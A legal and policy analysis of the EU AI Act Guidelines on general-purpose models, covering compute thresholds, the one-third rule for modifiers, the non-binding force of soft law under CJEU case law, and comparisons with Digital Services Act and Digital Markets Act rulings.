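Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has systemic-risk status. If Sorrel knows the compute figure, it can use up to 10^25 FLOP on a modification before it becomes a provider, but if it doesn't, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24. A modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore make Sorrel a provider only if it didn't know the figure, although the resulting model would be the same either way.

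| Original model | Limit if Sorrel knows the compute | Limit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic-risk status | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, designated as systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The gap is widest for ordinary models just below the systemic-risk threshold. The fallback treats them all as if they had used only 10^23 FLOP, so the limit for the 6.3 × 10^24 model falls by a factor of more than sixty. For a model that the Commission designated despite its low compute, not knowing the real figure raises the limit, because the fallback is higher than a third of that figure.

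A cautious fallback has some logic, because without one a company could avoid becoming a provider by not asking how much compute the original used. But the fallback mostly penalises companies that have asked and received no answer. They could use outside estimates such as Epoch AI's, but some of these are too rough to meet the 30% margin. A company in Sorrel's position therefore can't be sure whether it may use the higher limit.

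### From guidance to a duty to notify

For an ordinary model, the consequences of becoming a provider are mild. Sorrel has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary only need to cover the data it added. The Commission bases this on recital 109, which limits a modifier's obligations to the modification.

Crossing one third has much heavier consequences if the original is a systemic-risk model. In paragraph 70 of the Guidelines, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, which makes it a systemic-risk model. Sorrel must notify the Commission under Article 52(1) and take on all the other duties of a systemic-risk provider. The AI Office's draft explicitly required a new risk assessment of the whole model. The Commission left that sentence out of the final text, but did not limit the assessment to Sorrel's changes.

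The Commission lists two events that currently trigger the duty to notify. One is reaching 10^25 FLOP, which is in the Act. The other is modifying a model with high-impact capabilities beyond the one-third limit, which is only in the Guidelines. The Guidelines describe themselves as non-binding, but a company that ignores the duty still risks a fine.

In most cases, the one-third rule adds less than it seems to. Under the Commission's counting rules, the compute used to produce existing weights counts toward any model built from them. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, any modified version is also above 10^25, and the Act's own presumption applies to it. Read that way, the one-third rule spares companies that make small changes to such a model from becoming providers of a systemic-risk model themselves.

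The Guidelines go further than the Act when the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the Commission has designated a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and Sorrel modifies it with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 8.5 × 10^24, so the presumption in Article 51(2) doesn't apply. But Sorrel has used more than a third of the original compute, so under paragraph 70 the Commission presumes high-impact capabilities. If guidelines lack the legal force to impose duties on this basis, a company in Sorrel's position would have reason to challenge them.

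The final text also has a gap that the draft didn't have. Suppose an ordinary model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Sorrel adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, Sorrel would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, because the original provider had no duty to. The Commission didn't repeat this rule in its section on modifiers. Sorrel has used only 22% of the original compute, so by the indicative criterion it isn't a provider, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. A model with up to a third more compute than 10^25 could therefore reach the market without anyone having systemic-risk duties for it, unless the Commission argued that the change was significant even though it didn't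 meet the indicative criterion.

### Testing behaviour instead of counting compute

Two of the outside studies that the JRC published propose replacing both numbers with tests of what a model does. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying general-purpose models by measuring a model's ability in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

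Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, apply the same four scores to modified models. They would test the model before and after the change and add up how much each score moved, whether up or down. The modified model would count as new if the total exceeded some limit. If Sorrel's training moved the scores from 4, 5, 4 and 3 to 4, 5, 4.5 and 4.5, the total would be 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

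They prefer this sum to the largest single difference, which would be 1.5 here, because it can track repeated changes. If each round of training pushes every score further in the same direction, the distances for the rounds add up to the distance between the first model and the last. A company could then no longer stay under the limit by splitting a large modification into small ones, something the Commission's rule does not prevent.

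The other method in the study compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options in a multiple-choice test and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If observed agreement is 0.8 and chance agreement is 0.6, the similarity is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. The two methods can disagree because a modified model might get as many questions right as before, but different ones, which would leave its ability scores unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because general-purpose models are defined by the range of tasks they can perform, and because comparing answers depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

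They set no limit for either method and describe that as a policy choice. They admit that testing "may be moderately burdensome" and suggest easier proxies, including compute, cost and the amount of data. But they first want experiments to test how well each proxy predicts a change in behaviour. A researcher would apply one common technique at different strengths to several models and measure how much the scores changed.

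The Commission chose compute without citing any such experiment. It bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will change a model significantly. The study gives good reasons to doubt that the same fraction of compute suits every technique. Some kinds of fine-tuning train only a small set of added parameters and use much less compute than full retraining. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, can change its behaviour, but the study doesn't list compute as an applicable measure for it. Removing skills from a model is also much easier than adding them.

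The last point matters most for safety, because somebody who trains a systemic-risk model to stop refusing dangerous requests may change its risk greatly with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third test will almost never catch this, although "systemic risk" is one of the three things that the Commission says a modification can significantly change. The ability scores might miss it too, because the training adds no knowledge and only makes the model comply more often. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but leave that for later work.

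### The case for a simple test

The sharpest general criticism comes from *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), which argues that compute thresholds break with the principle that law shouldn't favour one technology over another. It also argues that they lead companies and officials to check whether a model meets the number instead of whether it has the qualities the law is concerned with. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, though Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche write in a personal capacity.

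They add that fine-tuning creates a grey area in which a general-purpose model gradually becomes a specialised one. They note that the one-third rule works only if somebody can identify the modification and verify its size, and they recommend that the AI Office reconsider compute thresholds for both general-purpose and systemic-risk models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) raises a similar concern about finished AI systems, whose operators need to anticipate which changes will bring new obligations.

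Meyers and colleagues mention the number of users as an alternative that is easier to measure and harder to game. It could work as a measure of risk, but it doesn't help decide whether a model is general-purpose, since a transcription model with fifty million users still only transcribes. A developer also can't count users before release, when it needs to know whether the duties apply.

The Commission defends both numbers mainly as a way to spare small companies. It wanted the conditions to be "simple to check" because so many developers have to work out whether they are providers. A spokesperson told The Stack that companies should be able to assess fairly easily whether the 10^23 criterion covers their models. The Commission's FAQ says that the 10^23 criterion is "not an absolute rule" and that the high limit for modifications leaves most fine-tuning outside the regime.

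This is convincing for the 10^23 threshold. A developer can estimate its training compute in an afternoon, while a full set of ability tests takes time and expertise that a small company may not have. Meyers and colleagues indirectly support the Commission. They expect the systemic-risk threshold to become less useful as the AI Office gets to know a manageable number of providers, and contrast this with EU merger control, where simple thresholds have stayed useful because there are so many cases. There are hundreds of models around 10^23, so the lower threshold looks more like merger control. Its errors also do less harm, because a misclassified developer mostly has to produce some documents.

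The one-third rule is harder to defend on the same grounds, because it is simple only for a company that knows the original model's training compute. The Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the things a provider must document for the AI Office, but not among those it must pass on to companies building on its model. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk may not have to give those companies any documentation at all, although outsiders can most easily modify their models. If the Commission asked every provider to publish its training compute to two significant figures, the precision it already requires in notifications, Sorrel would rarely need the fallback.

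## The legal force of the guidelines and the demands of legal certainty

The 10^23 figure, the one-third rule and the list of computation that counts towards the thresholds all come from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind companies. The Commission still uses these rules to decide whom to investigate. A company that wants to rely on one of them, or to ignore it, needs to know how a court would treat it.

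### What Article 96 allows

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the Act's practical implementation. It lists topics such as the prohibited uses of AI, the duties for high-risk systems and the definition of an AI system. General-purpose models weren't on the list that legislators adopted in 2024, but the words "in particular" before the list allow the guidelines to cover them too. The Commission must update its guidelines when it thinks this necessary, and national governments or the AI Office can ask it to. Article 96 does not let the Commission create new duties.

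The European Commission accepts in paragraph 9 of the Guidelines that they don't bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also says it will base its enforcement on them. It keeps some freedom, because it promises to assess each case individually and can amend or withdraw the Guidelines. Since the Commission alone enforces the rules for models, a provider can't hope that a national regulator will interpret those rules differently.

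The Commission wrote the Guidelines quickly. It consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025, presented a version to national governments through the European AI Board on 30 June and approved the text on 18 July. Parliament and the Council could not veto the Guidelines, though they could have vetoed a delegated act.

### Four judgments on soft law

Lawyers call texts like the Guidelines soft law, and the EU courts have been working out their legal effects for decades. Two invented companies show what the main judgments mean in practice. Larkspur trained a small language model with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, concluded from the Guidelines that the model isn't general-purpose, and prepared no documentation. Bracken used 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that drafts contracts, and disputes that this makes it the provider of a general-purpose model.

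In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), a worker in Belgium relied on two Commission recommendations to argue that a hand condition should be recognised as an occupational disease. The Court of Justice held that recommendations can't create rights that people can enforce in court, but that national courts must take them into account. The Commission's guidelines aren't formally recommendations, but a national judge would be unwise to ignore them, because the Commission is the only authority that enforces these rules.

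National courts will mostly encounter the Guidelines in private disputes. Suppose a publisher sues Larkspur for having no copyright policy. The judge has to consider the 10^23 figure, which favours Larkspur, but must decide under the Act's own definition and can ask the Court of Justice what that definition means. It isn't clear that the publisher could bring such a case. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the courts haven't settled whether private parties can enforce that older law either. A customer might also refuse to pay Bracken, claiming that it broke a contractual promise to comply fully with the AI Act. The customer could cite the Guidelines as evidence, but would still have to show that Bracken's model performs a wide range of tasks.

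*Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005) gives Larkspur more protection. The Commission had fined a cartel of heating-pipe manufacturers using guidelines published after the cartel had ended. The Court held that an authority limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will follow them. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. The Commission therefore can't treat 6 × 10^22 FLOP as enough in Larkspur's case while leaving similar companies alone.

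That protection is limited because the Guidelines themselves allow exceptions in both directions. If the Commission finds Larkspur's model unusually versatile, it is still applying the Guidelines. Larkspur can't hold the Commission to the compute threshold, though it can insist on an explanation of why its model is exceptional.

Larkspur also can't count on the threshold staying the same. The pipe manufacturers lost their complaint about the new fining method because the Court held that companies must expect the Commission to raise the level of fines. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^22 next year, Larkspur would probably have to comply from then on. A fine for the earlier period would be much harder to defend, because the cartel had been illegal all along, whereas Larkspur had followed the regulator's published reading, and Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional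 or negligent infringements. In *Schenker* (C-681/11), the Court refused to spare companies that had relied on a law firm and a national competition authority, but Larkspur relied on the authority that would impose the fine.

Bracken can cite *Kotnik* (C-526/14), decided in 2016. Slovenia had rescued its banks and wiped out some investors, as a Commission communication on state aid for banks recommended. The Court held that the communication bound the Commission but placed no independent obligations on member states. A government could propose a rescue that didn't meet the communication's criteria, and the Commission had to consider whether exceptional circumstances justified it. By the same logic, exceeding 10^23 FLOP can't by itself impose duties on Bracken, and the Commission has to consider Bracken's evidence that drafting contracts is the only thing the model does well.

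*Kotnik* also shows why soft law works so well without being binding. A government that followed the communication could expect approval, while one that didn't put its banks at risk. Bracken can similarly spend some weeks on documentation or risk a fine, and many companies in its position will write the documents.

Bracken could not ask the EU courts to annul the Guidelines if they have no binding legal effects, but a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid. The Court confirmed both points in *FBF* (C-911/19) in 2021, after the French banking federation objected to the European Banking Authority's guidelines on retail products. It upheld those guidelines because the authority had stayed within the powers that the legislature gave it.

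The federation could reach a national court because the French banking supervisor had announced that it would follow the guidelines, and French law let the federation challenge that announcement. No national authority has to make such an announcement for AI models. Bracken would therefore normally have to wait until the Commission takes a binding decision against it, then challenge that decision in the General Court and argue that the Guidelines misread the Act. The Court accepted this kind of indirect challenge to the fining guidelines in *Dansk Rørindustri*.

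A systemic-risk provider like Tamarind is better off because it can obtain a decision under Article 52 and challenge it without breaking any rule. Bracken has no such procedure, so it can find out whether the Commission is right about 10^23 only by acting as if the Commission were wrong.

### What the courts mean by legal certainty

The courts usually hold that legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects foreseeable, especially when the rules can have adverse consequences for people and companies. Companies must be able to know their duties and act accordingly.

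Legal certainty is less demanding than it sounds. In *Dansk Rørindustri* the Court accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to work out its consequences, and it expected professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their business. Legislators can also use general terms and leave regulators and courts to clarify them over time. A company that spends tens of millions of euros on a training run is unlikely to persuade a court by objecting that it needed a lawyer and an engineer to estimate its compute.

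The principle of legal certainty does not guarantee a correct classification. Complaints that the threshold is out of date therefore belong under other principles, mainly proportionality and equal treatment.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides the closest test of these ideas. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about 10% of the population, counts as "very large" once the Commission designates it. It must then assess systemic risks, submit to independent audits and pay the Commission an annual fee. The same company can be covered by both this law and the AI Act. For example, Peers records that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026.

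Article 33 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission adopt a delegated act on how to count users. The Commission hadn't done so when it designated its first platforms in April 2023, and companies used their own methods.

One of those platforms was Zalando, an online fashion shop from Berlin that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), a press release on case T-348/23, the Commission counted more than 83 million users, nearly twice the threshold. Zalando put the number at about 30 million, a third below the threshold, arguing that the law covers only a platform's role as host for other people's content and that only part of its sales came from other sellers.

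Zalando argued that a law with such an unclear way of counting users violated legal certainty. The General Court disagreed on 3 September 2025. The law firm A&L Goodbody's analysis, *Zalando v Commission*, reports that the court rejected the argument that the duties were uncertain because the delegated act legislators had provided for was missing. The court also found it irrelevant that the Digital Markets Act, a sister law, contains much more detailed instructions for counting users.

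The court reasoned that because Zalando couldn't tell which of its visitors had seen other sellers' products, the Commission, when counting users, could assume that all of them had. If a court took the same approach to compute, AI developers who say they can't separate the computation behind useful synthetic data from the rest would have to count all of it.

Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the judgment leaves the uncertainty in place and that, without a common method, the law applies in an "incoherent, uneven" way. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the court had to decide the narrower question of whether the law was so unclear that it was invalid.

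Amazon instead challenged the threshold itself. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (General Court, T-367/23, 19 November 2025), it relied mainly on fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equal treatment. It did not dispute its user count, since, as the court noted, it had itself published a figure above 45 million. The court rejected the challenge, leaving legislators wide discretion to decide that platforms of this size, including online shops, can create systemic risks. The AI Act's threshold should be easier to defend, because a provider can rebut the presumption, whereas a platform with more than 45 million users has no comparable right to show that it is harmless.

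A third judgment followed on 14 October 2026, in a case brought by Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre, lists legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard among the issues. Technius also lost. The Commission had withdrawn Stripchat's designation in 2025, but the court still ruled on the case. An AI company whose model loses systemic-risk status during a lawsuit might therefore still get a judgment.

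It may need one, because these cases are slow. Zalando waited more than two years and four months from its designation to the first judgment. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase about 45-fold in that time. The General Court would assess the Commission's decision on the facts at the time of the decision, so a provider could lose a case about a model that is no longer considered advanced.

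None of this is final. Peers's summary, updated on 18 October 2026, lists appeals by Zalando (C-724/25 P) and Amazon (C-40/26 P) as pending, along with the Commission's cross-appeal in the Amazon case (C-47/26 P). Challenges from three other adult sites were still before the General Court. But every platform that has received a judgment on its designation so far has lost.

### The supervisory fee rulings

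A week after the Zalando judgment, the same court ruled against the Commission on the counting of the same users. Meta (T-55/24) and TikTok (T-58/24) had challenged the fees they had to pay for 2023 as very large platforms.

The fee must be proportionate to a platform's average number of users. The Commission didn't trust the platforms' own figures, because they had used different methods and some wouldn't disclose them. It therefore took data from two analytics companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, applied one method to every platform and attached a description of that method to each fee decision.

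In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court began by agreeing with the Commission that a common method was lawful, and even sensible, for reasons of transparency and equal treatment. It also accepted that the Commission could use outside data, because the rules listed reported figures, requested information and "any other information available" as alternatives, with no order of priority.

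The Commission lost because it had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Under Article 43(4) of the Digital Services Act, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts laying down the detailed methodology for the fees. It had adopted one, but on counting users that act only listed the three sources of information. The method itself appeared only in the annex to the fee decisions. The court held that the user count was an "essential and indispensable" part of calculating the fee, so the method for it belonged in a delegated act. By putting it in an annex, the Commission had avoided consulting national experts and giving Parliament and the Council the chance to object.

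In its defence, the Commission described the annex as a mere explanation of its reasoning. The court replied that the annex's wording, content and length were those of a general document meant for all providers. The Commission also said that a detailed delegated act would need updating almost every year and would be "counter-productive". The court pointed out that legislators had foreseen changes in technology and had given the Commission delegated powers for that reason. It also rejected an argument about business secrets because the annex contained none.

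eucrim's *Case T-055/24* summarises the Meta ruling in the same terms. Neither judgment settled whether the method itself was any good. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, called these procedural wins that left open whether measuring users with third-party data is fair.

The companies didn't get their money back either. The court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place, because both companies still owed some fee and refunds could have left the Commission unable to pay for its supervision. The court also cited legal certainty, a principle that companies usually invoke against the Commission.

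The Commission was given up to 12 months from the day the judgments became final to repair the defect. According to PYMNTS, a spokesperson called this a "purely formal correction" and spoke of adopting a delegated act. On 20 November 2025, the Commission appealed the Meta judgment (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*). It also appealed the TikTok judgment, so neither judgment is final and the 12 months haven't started.

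The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 31 March, lists both appeals (C-744/25 P and C-745/25 P) among eleven pending cases about fees for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Amazon, Google, Zalando and Stripchat have joined the litigation. There is no public sign that the Court of Justice had decided either appeal by early December 2026.

### From users to compute

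The fee rulings seem at first sight to threaten the annex on training compute. The annex and the method for counting users in those cases both explain how to calculate a number with legal consequences, and both are general texts written for every provider. The Commission also defends both by pointing to changing technology, an argument the General Court did not accept for user counts.

Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on "measurement and calculation methodologies" for the technical documentation of general-purpose models, and it specifically mentions the part of that documentation that covers computational resources. Legislators therefore considered how to measure compute, and they chose a procedure that lets Parliament and the Council object.

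The two cases differ in the most important respect, however, because the Commission had to set the fee method by delegated act, whereas Article 53(5) only empowers it to adopt one. That power resembles the optional power over user counts in the Zalando case, where the court saw no problem in the Commission's failure to use it. Article 53(5) also concerns documentation, not the threshold. Article 51(3) does contain the word "shall", but it covers amending the thresholds and supplementing the benchmarks and indicators, not defining an operation.

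The fee method also directly determined how much TikTok had to pay. The annex on compute, by contrast, lets providers choose how to estimate compute and accepts a 30% error. If Tamarind ends up in court, the Commission will argue that its decision rests on Article 51 and that the annex merely explains how the Commission interprets "cumulative amount of computation".

Suppose Tamarind leaves out the 4 × 10^24 FLOP it used to generate private synthetic data, calculates a total below 10^25 and doesn't notify the Commission, which then fines it. Tamarind cites the TikTok judgment and argues that only a delegated act could have required it to count that compute. It would probably lose, because recital 111 already mentions synthetic data generation. A recital can't create a duty, but courts use recitals to interpret vague words, and Tamarind could have reached the Commission's reading without the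 Guidelines.

The argument would be much stronger against a rule with no basis in the Act's text. The best candidate is paragraph 70 of the Guidelines, which can make a company like Sorrel a systemic-risk provider under the one-third rule even if total compute stays below 10^25. If the Commission relied on that fraction alone, it would be attaching a legal presumption to a number that neither legislators nor a delegated act had set. The warning in the fee rulings that the Commission can't use an annex to avoid scrutiny would fit such a case well, although the rulings wouldn't decide it because they depended on the wording of another law.

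Sorrel might also win and gain little, because the court could keep the decision in effect for a few months. The General Court kept the fee decisions in effect because nobody doubted that the platforms owed something. It would have less reason to do so here, since the dispute would be over whether Sorrel has systemic-risk duties at all. But it might still maintain the decision if it worried about leaving the model unsupervised.

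### Guidance or legislation

Supporters of the Guidelines have the easier case on practical grounds. A developer with five employees can learn almost nothing from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which refers to "significant generality" and a "wide range of distinct tasks". With the Commission's number, it can judge roughly whether its model is covered, and *Dansk Rørindustri* prevents the regulator from abandoning that number arbitrarily. Guidelines are also easy to correct. The Commission replaced the draft's 10^22 with 10^23 within three months, whereas replacing a badly chosen figure in a delegated act would have taken far longer.

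The opposing argument is that the Commission changed the duties of everyone whose model lay between the two figures without asking Parliament or the Council for approval. Under the EU treaties, legislators must decide the essential elements of a law themselves. They can let the Commission supplement or amend the rest, but they must define the limits of that power and can keep a veto over its use. None of these controls apply to a non-binding text, yet it still changes what companies do because the institution that wrote it can fine them.

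The lack of judicial review is most serious where the Guidelines reduce coverage. A company that has to count too much compute can eventually sue. But if the Commission counts too little, for example by excluding publicly accessible synthetic data although recital 111 makes no such distinction, the provider has no reason to complain and nobody else has a decision to challenge. Courts may therefore never review the most generous parts of the annex, however doubtful they are.

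The 10^23 figure seems defensible, as long as the Commission treats it as evidence and actually examines models like Bracken's. The counting rules are harder to defend because they determine whether the Act's own threshold applies, and so come closer to changing the law's reach. They would be better placed in a delegated act. If the Commission used Article 53(5) to define training compute for documentation, a different definition for the threshold would be hard to justify. The General Court insisted in the TikTok case that "active recipients" must mean the same thing throughout the Digital Services Act, and the same reasoning would apply to compute. A delegated act would give providers a binding definition, which Parliament and the Council could reject. The Commission could still update it, though only with several months' notice.

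That solution isn't available for the other two numbers, 10^23 and one third. The AI Act gives the Commission delegated powers over the systemic-risk thresholds, several annexes and the measurement of compute, but not over the definition of a general-purpose model or the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. Only a legislative amendment could make the two numbers binding, and the legislators who reopened the Act in 2026 left both in the Guidelines.

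## How rebuttals have fared under the Digital Markets Act

The Commission has not yet published a decision on a rebuttal under the AI Act. The closest precedent is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which also presumes that a company has a legal status if it meets fixed numerical thresholds, and lets the company argue that it is an exception. The Commission almost certainly took the "manifestly" test in its AI Guidelines from Article 3(5) of the DMA. It has ruled on at least fourteen rebuttals under the DMA since 2023, and some of those rulings have gone to court.

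### How a platform becomes a gatekeeper

The DMA calls a company a "gatekeeper" if businesses depend on one of its services to reach their customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above its rivals' in search results. Article 3 sets three qualitative conditions for the status, and the law presumes each is met when a company reaches certain figures. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) sets out these figures.

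| Condition | When the law presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |
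| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission and must attach any arguments against the presumption. Once it has complete information, the Commission has 45 working days to accept the arguments or to reject them and designate the company. If the arguments have merit but aren't conclusive, it can open a market investigation, in which it gathers evidence from rivals and customers and aims to finish within five months. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply, so a company has no gatekeeper duties for a service while the Commission is still considering its first rebuttal.

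### Twelve acceptances and two rejections

The Commission announced most of the following outcomes in press releases. Times run from the company's notification to the Commission's decision.

| Service | Main argument | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com | Email is an open system, so businesses can reach users through any provider | Accepted, September 2023 | 2 months |
| Samsung's browser | Low use | Accepted, September 2023 | 2 months |
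| TikTok | A challenger whose users also use rival apps | Rejected, September 2023 | 2 months |
| Messenger | Too closely tied to Facebook to be a gateway of its own | Rejected, September 2023 | 2 months |
| iMessage | Small compared with rival messaging services | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 | 7 months |
| Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Small compared with the market leaders | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 | 7 months |
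| X Ads, TikTok Ads | Small share of online advertising | Accepted, May 2024 | 2½ months |
| X (the social network) | Limited importance to businesses | Accepted after investigation, October 2024 | 7½ months |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Low use and small scale | Accepted, February 2026 | 2½ months |

Companies' rebuttals succeeded for twelve services and failed for two. Seven of the twelve succeeded without an investigation. The Commission opened five investigations into rebuttals, and all five ended in the company's favour. The first four took five months and a week, and the one into X took five months and three days, so the Commission roughly met its five-month target.

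Companies chose which services to contest, which may make the test look easier to pass than it is. Microsoft contested Bing, which has a small fraction of Google's traffic, but Alphabet didn't argue that Google Search is unimportant. In the first round the Commission designated 22 services and eventually decided not to designate seven others, so about a quarter of the services above the thresholds avoided designation. The count of rebuttals probably also misses some that were rejected. The Commission publicly names a service when it accepts a rebuttal, but a failed argument may appear only in the middle of a long designation decision.

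Most of the companies that won argued that their service was over the threshold but far behind the leader. The General Court has now endorsed this argument for Microsoft's Edge. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), a press release of 2 September, the Commission could rely on Edge's low use and compare it with other browsers. It could also consider that Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that Microsoft doesn't fully control.

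Opera, a Norwegian browser maker that competes with Edge, brought the case. It wanted the regime to cover Edge because people who buy a Windows computer have to use Edge to download any other browser. Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, quotes its complaint that Edge has a "durable and privileged position on Windows". The court wasn't persuaded that pre-installation made up for low use. But it accepted that Opera was entitled to sue, so a rival can challenge a decision to exempt a company.

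A rival AI developer might try the same if the Commission accepted Tamarind's arguments, but would find it harder to show that the decision directly concerned it. The DMA exists partly to keep markets open to companies like Opera, whereas the systemic-risk rules protect the public from dangerous models.

### ByteDance's arguments

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, brought the case that settled most of the law on rebuttals. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and on 5 September the Commission designated it without opening an investigation. The General Court fast-tracked the case and dismissed it on 17 July 2024.

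ByteDance didn't dispute that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the required number. But the company argued that the figures were misleading, because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and most of its market value came from China. It also said that it had no "ecosystem" of linked services like those of Meta and Alphabet, that its users were also on Instagram and Facebook, and that advertisers spent little on TikTok. Rivals had also copied its short-video format and were growing quickly.

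The company complained that the Commission had dismissed some of these points because they weren't expressed in figures. The court agreed that the Commission couldn't do that. A company may use any argument, in numbers or in words, if it relates directly to one of the presumptions. The law's preamble rules out only economic arguments about market definition or the efficiencies of a company's conduct. The court pointed out that a narrower reading would make the presumption of a durable position impossible to rebut, because the only evidence the preamble mentions on that point is the number of years above the thresholds, and any company facing the presumption has already been above them for three years.

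ByteDance gained little from being allowed to make its arguments. The court found that the company had only asserted that it lacked an ecosystem, without describing its EU services or how they fitted together. ByteDance had the burden of proof. The court accepted that a company can't be expected to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but ByteDance knew its own services better than anyone.

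ByteDance's other evidence failed for more specific reasons. Its data showed that more than 65% of the users of each social network it listed also used two others, so sharing users with rivals was normal across the industry. If that were enough to avoid designation, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper. The figures showing low business use of TikTok covered only accounts formally registered as businesses. Registration was optional, and TikTok had introduced it in 2022 in only some countries. In response to the argument that TikTok was a challenger, the court held that a durable position doesn't have to be unassailable, and TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years.

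The court also found that the Commission had made two legal errors. It had treated ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, although turnover is one of the law's measures of impact. It had also treated advertising revenue as irrelevant because the DMA lists advertising as a separate type of service, although both services ran on the same platform. Neither error changed the result, because the rest of the Commission's reasoning was enough to support it.

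### How the court read "manifestly"

ByteDance argued that a company should get an investigation if it raises doubts about the presumption. The General Court required more because Article 3(5) contains the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments call the presumption into question, but it doesn't have to disprove the presumption conclusively.

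This leaves a wide range between mere doubt and proof, and the judgment gives little guidance on where in that range a case has to fall. Verfassungsblog (2024) criticised the combination of a reversed burden of proof and a high standard of evidence as a limit on the rights of the defence. That criticism is fair for cases in the middle of the range, but ByteDance had just reported 125 million users and was hardly in the middle. It is difficult to see it winning under any standard much higher than the one it argued for.

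ByteDance appealed in September 2024 (C-627/24 P). At the hearing on 12 May 2026, it told the judges that it only needed to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* explains that one part of Article 3(5) requires a company to "demonstrate" that it doesn't meet the conditions, while another lets the Commission investigate if the company's arguments manifestly call the presumptions into question. ByteDance said that the General Court had merged these two tests into one that almost nobody could pass. According to Courthouse News, it also warned that the law was catching fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched giants. The Commission replied that it was meant to act before a platform became untouchable.

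On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice on the case, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) goes through the opinion in detail in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi kept the standard for rebuttals but called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" to describe it "unfortunate". Arguments must be, in Biondi's words, "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Under the DMA, the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company meets the standard, but Biondi reads this to mean that the Commission can't reject the company's arguments without one.

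Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, objects that this standard has no basis in competition law. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the judgment under appeal. Schrepel contrasts the standard with ordinary competition cases, where the authority has to prove its case and companies can bring new evidence to court. The contrast is fair, but legislators deliberately wrote a presumption into the DMA to avoid long cases of that kind.

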